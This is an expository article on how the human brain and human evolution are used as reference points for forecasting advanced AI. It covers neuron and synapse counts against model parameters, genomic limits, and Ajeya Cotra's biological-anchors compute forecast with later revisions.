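# The human brain and human evolution as reference points for forecasting advanced AI

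## What is being compared, and why humans are the reference point

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use humans as a reference point because the human brain, with its evolutionary history, is the one worked example available. People use this example to estimate when machines will match humans at most mental work, how hard that is to achieve, and how fast machines would keep improving afterwards. They do this in three main ways. They compare the computation a brain performs with that of a machine, treat the course of evolution as evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce, and use the change from ape to human as a guide to how quickly ability can rise.

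These comparisons mix biology with computing, and each field brings its own units.

### Brains, networks and units of computation

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. In the simplified picture that the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) used, a neuron either fires or does not, and after firing it needs about a millisecond before it can fire again. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists believe that much of learning consists of changes in those strengths. In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that much of what happens in an organism depends on the chemistry of the blood and other fluids, which this simplified picture omits.

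An artificial neural network is loosely based on the layout of the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These weights are the network's parameters, and each corresponds very roughly to the strength of a synapse.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a rate. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Much writing on the subject uses "FLOPS" for both, which can be confusing because estimates for the brain usually concern a rate and estimates for building an AI system usually concern a total.

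The same distinction separates running a model from training it. Suppose a language model, a network that produces text one word-fragment at a time, has 100 billion parameters and uses each of them once per fragment. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes about 200 billion FLOP per fragment. Training takes roughly three times as much per fragment because it also involves calculating how every parameter should change. Training on ten trillion fragments therefore takes about 3 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough to run the finished model for 30 trillion fragments.

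The amount of computation needed to run a human brain is at least well defined, even though published estimates of its FLOP/s differ by several powers of ten. The amount needed to train one is harder to define. It might include only one childhood and education, or also the evolution that shaped the newborn brain, and the choice changes the estimate enormously.

### Four meanings of "more complex than a human"

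The simplest meaning is a larger number of parts. Von Neumann used this meaning when he compared the human nervous system, with something like 10¹⁰ neurons, to the computing machines of 1948, with a few thousand to perhaps ten thousand or more elements. Anyone can count parts after defining what a part is, but the count is a poor guide to ability. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and added that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

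Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest complete description. A string of a million zeros is long, but the short instruction "write a million zeros" reproduces it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a fixed programming language. Von Neumann came close to this idea well before the definition existed. He considered everything that a person will accept as a triangle, including figures with curved sides, figures with gaps and mere patches of shading, and then the broader notion of visual likeness in general. He thought that nobody could write that notion down in a practical amount of space, and that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be its simplest description.

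A third meaning is the amount of computation, either the total or the rate. The fourth is the range of tasks a system can perform, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether AI will surpass humans. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates it with ants, which build complex tunnels and run a working colony but lack the human capacity to adapt to diverse situations. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) lists several definitions of general intelligence, including a common one, the capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments.

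A file of a trillion random digits shows how these meanings differ. It has a trillion parts, and its shortest description is almost certainly about as long as the file itself, but it computes nothing and can do nothing. Few files can be shortened much, because there are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one file in a thousand therefore has a description that saves more than ten bits.

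A chess program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game before each move is almost the opposite case. It would take only a few pages of code, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. But it would need far more computation than any feasible machine could perform, and it could only play chess.

| | Parts | Shortest description | Computation | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
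| File of a trillion random digits | A trillion digits | About as long as the file | None | None |
| Chess program that searches to the end of the game | A few pages of code | Short | Beyond any feasible machine | One |
| Human brain | About 10¹⁰ neurons on the 1948 count | Unknown | Estimates differ by several powers of ten | Very wide |

We can't tell from appearances whether something has a long or a short description. Turing (1950) reported a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

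Many arguments about AI use a number from one column of the table to support a conclusion about another. For example, someone might expect a model to outthink people because it has more parameters than the brain has synapses. This inference goes from a count of parts to a claim about performance on tasks, so it needs a separate reason to connect the two.

### A sample of one

Researchers use humans as the reference point because they have no alternative. The wiki entry *Evolution*, which collects examples of how writers on AI risk use biology, describes hominid evolution as the only available example of fully general intelligence at the human level. Apes, crows and whales show some of the same abilities, but none of them does mathematics or builds computers.

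The human brain proves that some arrangement of matter can produce general intelligence, and can do so with little mass and energy. Klotz gives the usual figures of about 2% of body mass and about 20% of the body's resting energy. But a single case can't show how often evolution produces such minds, how much they vary, or whether the human brain is larger than it needs to be for what it does. It also can't show which features general intelligence requires and which merely came along with it, because language, hands, long childhoods and large social groups all occur together in the one species that has it.

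Humans are also far from a randomly chosen case, because the people studying them are human. Klotz argues that this biases the criteria, because humans judge success by technology and control of the environment, which are what general intelligence is good at. If the criterion were how long a lineage lasts, horseshoe crabs, at more than 450 million years, would outrank *Homo sapiens*, at about 300,000, by a factor of 1,500. The argument mainly concerns whether general intelligence is good for a species. It doesn't challenge the observation that humans perform a wider range of tasks than any other animal, but it does undercut the picture of evolution as a climb towards human minds, which makes such minds look like an expected result.

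*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, so "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mean different things. If generality is defined by human cognition, whatever humans can do will count as general. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) takes a compatible view, that unlimited generality is probably out of reach for any system with realistic resources, but that humans are unlikely to be at the maximum. If that is right, the human level is one point on a scale whose top is unknown, and there is no special reason to expect machines to stop there.

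Language models now perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so for some purposes they may well count as a second case alongside humans. But they are a poor independent check on the human case, because they learned from text that humans wrote, and any feature they share with humans may come from that text.

### What each comparison can answer

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate how much hardware would be enough for advanced AI. If a brain does its work at some rate of computation, a machine with the same rate should be able to do the same work, given the right software. This reasoning does not indicate when that software will exist. It also does not show that the brain's rate is necessary, so a machine might need much less.

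Evolution provides evidence about how hard the software is to find. The Alignment Forum's entry gives the basic argument that a slow and erratic process produced human intelligence, so intelligent people with a plan should be able to produce it much faster. The sample of one is most limiting here, because a single success could have come from either an easy search or an extremely lucky one.

The evolution of humans from earlier apes is relevant to how quickly AI capabilities might grow. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar bodies and brains of the same general design, but only humans have reached the Moon. The comparison can show that a modest biological change was once followed by a very large change in what a species could do. To use this to forecast AI, a forecaster has to know what caused the change in ability and whether the same cause operates when engineers enlarge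 or redesign an AI system.

### Where the comparisons come from

Turing's 1950 essay outlines all three. Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, wanted to know what a machine would need to do well in the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. He wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the lower values and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of the total. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play took more than 10⁹ digits, which he estimated was half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was not worried about speed, because the machine parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did.

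The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reasoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. At that rate, they would write about 10⁹ digits. That guess looks low today, because the 100-billion-parameter model described above occupies 1.6 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits per parameter, about 1,600 times as much. Turing used a guess about storage, which belongs with the number of parts, to support a conclusion about ability.

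Turing wanted a quicker method than using sixty programmers. Thinking about how an adult mind develops led him to propose building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The experimenter would try one design, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would not have to wait for a random mutation to correct it.

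The essay also contains a forerunner of the argument about pace. Turing suggested that an idea entering most human minds produces, on average, less than one further idea, so the effect dies away, as it does when a neutron enters an atomic pile below the critical size. In his view, a few human minds are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory, while animals' minds are definitely below the threshold. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He did not claim that the analogy proved anything, and called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief".

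Two years earlier, von Neumann had raised the question of a threshold in construction rather than thought. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods their lines grow more complex. Yet an automaton that builds another seems to need both a complete description of the product and the machinery to carry it out, which should always make the product simpler than the builder. He resolved this conflict with a design in which one component builds whatever an instruction describes, another copies the instruction, and a controller makes them take turns and puts the copy into the new machine. When the instruction describes the whole assembly, the assembly reproduces itself. If the instruction also describes some further device, changes to that part of it pass to later generations without destroying their ability to reproduce. He concluded that complexity tends to decay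 below a certain minimum level, but can sustain itself and even increase above it. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the conditions under which evolution becomes possible, not just for self-copying, which crystals manage without growing in complexity.

The implications of von Neumann's threshold for AI depend on what "complexity" means. He admitted that nobody had clearly formulated the concept, and noted that a larger product needs a larger instruction. If complexity means the length of the shortest description, a machine that follows fixed rules and takes in nothing from outside cannot build anything much more complex than itself, because a description of the machine and its running time is also a description of the product. Living things avoid this limit because mutation supplies random variation and the environment selects from it.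 If complexity instead means the range or quality of tasks performed, the limit does not apply. For example, a short program can become skilled at chess by playing against itself.

Good's 1965 paper turned the idea of machines that build better machines into a forecast. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He was answering, among others, B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.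 He gave no argument for the factor of two, and much of the later dispute about sudden gains concerns whether anything like it is true. A collection of his quotations at organism.earth includes his judgement that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

By Good's figures, the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, all working at the same time. Computers might pulse a million times faster, but they did far fewer things at once, so he expected that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel". But he noted that neurons are unreliable and that the brain presumably uses many of its operations for redundancy to compensate, so a machine made of reliable components might need far fewer operations than the brain.

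## Counting parts: neurons, synapses, genes and model parameters

Modern counts of the neurons in the human brain are well above von Neumann's figure of 10¹⁰. The usual figure, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. Thousands of papers cite that study, but it examined only four brains.

### Eighty-six billion neurons, from four brains

Nobody can count a brain's neurons one at a time, and estimates from small tissue samples can be inaccurate because cell density varies so much between regions. Azevedo's group avoided this problem with the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns the tissue into a uniform liquid. As *All brains are made of this* describes it, the experimenter breaks up preserved tissue in a detergent solution that bursts the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, then collects the nuclei in a known volume of liquid. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly,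 so the experimenter can count those in a few drops and calculate the total. To find how many came from neurons, the experimenter checks what fraction contain NeuN, a protein that marks neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applied the method to eight carnivore species, treats them as too rare to affect the totals.

The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, examined what can be concluded from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. The 2009 paper gave the mean, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest neuron counts, from which Goriely calculated the other two. The reconstructed counts are 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The margin of error for a mean is t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains and t is a factor that is larger for smaller samples.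 With s = 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.18, the margin is 13 billion, and the 95% confidence interval for the average man is 73 to 99 billion neurons.

The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their brains had 62 to 72 billion neurons, which gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The neuron counts from the two sets of brains don't overlap. Goriely considered age, sex, brain weight and unnoticed errors in the procedure, but found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

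This uncertainty matters fairly little for a comparison with machines, because 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two. The choice of which neurons to count matters more. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total, are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

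### Synapses against parameters

The number of synapses is much less certain. *Topological Properties of Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks* repeats a common textbook figure of about 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives a total of 8.6 × 10¹⁴ for 86 billion neurons. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves this kind of product to avoid counting each synapse twice, once for each neuron it joins. The halving is correct only if the average includes both incoming and outgoing connections. The average also varies with the brain region and the counting method. At 1,200 synapses per neuron, the total would be only about 10¹⁴. Writers therefore usually give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

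Parameter counts are exact when the developer publishes them. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to the announcement on the Kimi website. That made it the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) when it was released in July 2026. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the previous leading Chinese models had 1.6 trillion.

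A model's "active" parameters are the ones it uses for a given word-fragment. Large models now often contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each fragment. Kimi K3 picks 16 out of 896. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its active total as 104 billion, which includes the parts of the network that are always in use. The full count also depends on what is included. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 125 billion parameters "plus" a lookup table of 51 billion more.

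Most of the leading closed models are missing from this comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. xAI did give a count of 1.5 trillion for a Grok model, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Kimi K3 has the largest published count, but Moonshot conceded that it trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall.

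If the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, it has about 36 to 360 synapses for each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, and 100 to 1,000 for each parameter in Mistral Large 4. Counting only Kimi K3's active parameters would raise its ratio to roughly 960 to 9,600, but that comparison would be unfair because the brain doesn't use all of its synapses at every moment either.

### The same comparison in bits

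Comparing the number of synapses with the number of parameters assumes that a synapse and a parameter hold equal amounts of information. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, to estimate how much information a synapse can hold. They reconstructed the tissue in three dimensions from electron-microscope images and looked for places where one nerve fiber made two synapses onto the same branch of a receiving cell. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the cell controls a synapse's size, which is closely related to its strength.

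In 17 such pairs, the typical variation within a pair was 8.3% of the average size, while sizes across the sample varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues required neighboring sizes to be far enough apart that an ideal observer could distinguish them 69% of the time. Each size must then be about 17% larger than the one below it, so about 26 sizes fit into the range (ln 60 / ln 1.17). Since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7, they concluded that a synapse can store 4.7 bits.

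That figure comes from a few pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain. It also assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common, which they were not, so the average synapse in the sample stored somewhat less. But *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that a synapse can also store information through its location. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 neighboring cells, the choice of cell would store about ten bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength.

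*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information small language models store per parameter. The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 symbols, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Because the data contain no patterns, a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

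Morris and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible settings. They also cite an earlier estimate of about two bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels instead of random sequences and found only about 0.8. The result depends on the model and the task, and extending it to models 100,000 times larger is a guess.

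| Basis of comparison | Brain | Kimi K3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses or parameters | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 36 to 360 |
| Bits, at 4.7 per synapse and 16 per parameter | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 10 to 105 |
| Bits, at 4.7 per synapse and 3.6 per parameter | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 47 to 470 |
| Bits, at 4.7 per synapse and 0.8 per parameter | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 210 to 2,100 |

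Using the best-known measurements, 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter, hardly changes the ratio, but the two measure different things. Bartol and colleagues estimated how many states a synapse can be in, which is more like the 16 bits that a computer commonly sets aside for a parameter. Morris and colleagues measured how much a trained network retains, which is much less. When they doubled the space for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, retention rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. A brain presumably also retains less than its synapses could physically hold, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a brain. The brain's advantage changes by a factor of 20 depending on the unit, which is more than the tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses.

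### What fits in a genome

Measuring description length gives a very different result. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) reports that the human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs and 20,000 protein-coding genes. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most two bits. Rounding to 3 billion base pairs gives a maximum of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The information relevant to the brain must be less, because the genome contains many repeats and also specifies the rest of the body.

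The genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. Even if the list is sorted by sending neuron, so that each entry names only the receiving one, 10¹⁴ synapses need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. For 10¹⁵ synapses, the factor is about six million. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more.

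A small animal's genome can be large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so a table of which ones connect to which has 90,000 yes-or-no entries and takes up 11 kilobytes. The worm's genome, at about 100 million base pairs, could hold that table 2,000 times.

The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it has to encode rules for wiring one instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He used it to criticize approaches to AI that rely on data alone, because the rules an animal inherits compress much of what was useful to its ancestors. A rule that applies to millions of neurons also can't include much accidental detail, which might make inherited abilities more general.

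Researchers have since built the bottleneck into artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes one method in which a small "genomic" network generates all the connection strengths of a larger one. This imitates how growing nerve fibers find their partners through molecules on cell surfaces. A variant generates a probability distribution for each strength and then draws from it.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared such generated networks with directly trained ones on two tasks. One was to decide whether a series of inputs contains an odd or even number of ones, and the other was to remember a stimulus and match it with a later one. The generated networks did equally well, although their connections were far more compressible. In the directly trained networks, the connections within each module were less compressible for the matching task,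 even though that task was easier. A network's complexity is therefore a poor measure of how hard its task is.

These experiments show that a short description can produce a large and competent network. They used small networks and simple tasks, so they don't establish how much of human ability a genome could encode in this way.

### Does a small genome mean a simple learning rule?

Some people go further and argue that if the genome can't specify the brain's connections, the brain must learn almost everything, and its learning rule must be simple enough to fit in the genome. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) treats the genome's limited capacity as a reason to look for relatively simple rules that let a large network adapt. If the brain's rule is simple, researchers might hope to find it soon.

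The bound means that the genome can't contain a separately chosen learning rule for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. But at one byte per character and 50 characters per line, 750 megabytes would hold 15 million lines of code. If only 1% of that concerned learning, there would still be 150,000 lines, enough for hundreds of specialized mechanisms in different regions and at different ages. A learning rule that fits in the genome could therefore be very complicated for anyone trying to work it out. Even a short rule might be hard to find, as Turing's small, unpredictable program suggests.

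The usual reply is that development and experience supply what the genome leaves out. According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, Shuvaev and colleagues propose that evolution favors compact programs, which produce connections through growth, the brain's own electrical activity and experience. Growth can produce a very large pattern by applying a short rule repeatedly. Chance also plays a part, and probably determines many individual connections that neither genes nor experience do.

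Experience may supply less information than the brain's synaptic capacity suggests. To fill 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in 30 years, a person would have to store about 500,000 bits every second, asleep and awake. Much of the capacity therefore probably holds repetition, noise or structure that came from growth.

The reply weakens the argument for a simple rule but doesn't remove the genome's limit. An infant can't learn from experience without already having some way to learn. Experience can later add better methods, such as reading, note-taking and arithmetic, so an adult's way of learning may be much more elaborate than the one an infant inherits. The genome, given a living cell to read it, is therefore a reasonable upper bound on the inherited starting point, but not on the adult mind. Some forecasters have instead used the genome's size to guess how many parameters an AI system would need.

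### What the numbers imply about ability

Counts are most useful for estimating memory capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could memorize at most about 1.3 terabytes of random data, however long its training lasted. Counts also help to rank models of the same design with similar training, because larger ones tend to perform better.

Parameter count is a much less reliable guide to capability when models differ in design. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, to one with 4 billion, all active. On 256 arithmetic word problems, the larger model scored 93.75% and the smaller one 92.58%, a difference of three problems. Both scores were close to the maximum, so a harder test might well have separated the models. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts stayed near one trillion for three years while models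 improved greatly, but the leading companies stopped reporting theirs, so those counts may have grown in that time.

Having fewer parts can even help. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on real text began to do better on new text only once the training data exceeded what they could memorize. One explanation is that a network without room to store each example separately has to rely on what the examples have in common. This resembles the argument that a small genome favors general rules.

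Brains are no easier to rank. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more between individuals, yet nobody infers that some people can do twice as much as others. Brain weight isn't a reliable guide even to the number of neurons. Among the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the lightest (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion.

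Each part's contribution to ability also depends on the design. Moonshot estimates that changes in design and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computation into performance. In the brain, a synapse's contribution depends on how much computation a neuron performs on the signals it receives.

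## From the brain's computation to a date for human-level AI

A rough estimate of the whole brain's rate of computation is the number of synapses, times the number of signals each one receives per second, times the amount of computation each signal sets off. A typical synapse receives about 0.1 to 2 signals per second. If the response to each signal is equivalent to between 1 and 100 FLOP, then 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses perform between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Forecasters often use a middle value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

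The best-known attempt to turn this rate into a date is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), and then when someone could afford it. She used the term for AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Later writers often treat her forecast as one about AGI, although matching a person at most mental work is a different test. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The framework assumes that once enough computation is affordable, researchers can supply whatever else is missing within a few years.

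### Six estimates of the training compute

Cotra could not directly measure how much computation it takes to train such a system, so she based her guesses on six quantities from biology, called biological anchors. For three of them, she assumed that engineers would train a network of roughly the brain's size with 2020 methods.

She assumed this network would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs still seemed somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. To estimate its number of parameters, she noted that typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough to match the speeds at which people read, speak and react. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, and the network would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters,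 slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 100 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

A larger network also needs more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8, and calculated the total as:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the "seconds per example" the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a model must go through before it gets useful feedback on what it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while someone who runs a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year.

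The short-horizon estimate is easy to reproduce. According to a comment under Cotra's later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her median for the number of examples was 22 trillion. Multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by 32 seconds and 2.2 × 10¹³ examples gives 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to her median of 10³¹. The median rises by a factor of about 3,000 from the short to the medium horizon, and by about the same factor again from the medium to the long.

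The genome anchor keeps the brain's rate of computation and the long horizon, but it sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to control over a million times more computation than usual.

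She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about as large as the human one. Training a model as capable as a mouse would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $2 million by her estimate, assuming the model runs at 10¹¹ FLOP/s and needs one hour-long example for each of its 750 million parameters. Researchers had already tried and failed to build models that could learn a complex new game within minutes. She thought they should have succeeded if genome size determined how much computation training takes.

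The last two anchors are totals that don't depend on any particular network. One is the computation a single brain performs while growing up. The other is the computation all animal nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
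| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's rate, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, up to decades per example | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
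| None of these | | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. Adding them up from the top gives a running total of 35% at the genome anchor and 65% at the medium horizon, so the overall median is close to the medium-horizon value.

She also lowered the probability of the smallest totals, reasoning that if so little computation could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted everything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime estimate and 10% from the short-horizon estimate, and made little difference to the others.

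### The lifetime anchor and current models

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the brain's rate is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 10²² to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra set the median for this hypothesis a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion word-fragments, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a machine would have to acquire in some other way. Cotra then raised the median to about 10²⁸ because of the argument from markets.

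Her other reason came from a brief study in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared human technology with its natural counterparts. He found that human products typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as natural ones, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought training a model was more like making something than running it.

Training GPT-3 took around 10²³ FLOP, which is below the lifetime anchor. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion word-fragments. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per fragment, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor and more than twice the anchor's highest plausible value.

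Developers have probably done larger training runs since then. If training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch's figures imply for recent years, the largest run by October 2026 would use around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is only an extrapolation, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute.

Passing the anchor showed that a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough on its own, because engineers have now used hundreds of times that amount and the world economy isn't growing at 30% a year. But 10²⁴ FLOP might still be enough with a different learning method, since a child's brain learns with roughly that much, starting from what evolution has built into it. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation as a person's learning, but that doesn't make it 500 times as capable, because current methods may make worse use of computation.

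The comparison with Cotra's adjusted lifetime median of 10²⁸ FLOP is less straightforward, because her totals assume 2020 algorithms and each FLOP now achieves more. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 240 times its physical computation, or 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the median. At the rate she assumed, about 1.3 times a year, the total would be only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below the median. Even the higher figure is only mild evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, since half of its probability lies above the median.

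### From computation to a date

Cotra projected three quantities to estimate when someone could afford these totals. She expected spending on the largest training run to double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and algorithmic progress to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

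These amount to annual growth of about 1.4-fold in spending and 1.3-fold each in hardware and algorithms. Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, would therefore grow by the product of the three, about 2.4-fold a year.

A short calculation gives a date close to her final answer. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10²³. If compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, each tenfold increase takes 1/log₁₀ 2.4, or 2.6 years, so the full increase takes about 30 years, until around 2050.

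Cotra's full calculation used probability distributions for the required computation. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's article *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Part of the remaining probability comes from her assumption that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor underestimated the required computation.

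### Why the date was probably too late

By 2026, a median of 2052 looked late to many forecasters. In February of that year, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most current forecasts of AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thought Cotra had been right about most things, including the growing importance of computation and the vast investment in data centers. He thought her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%, a tripling each year.

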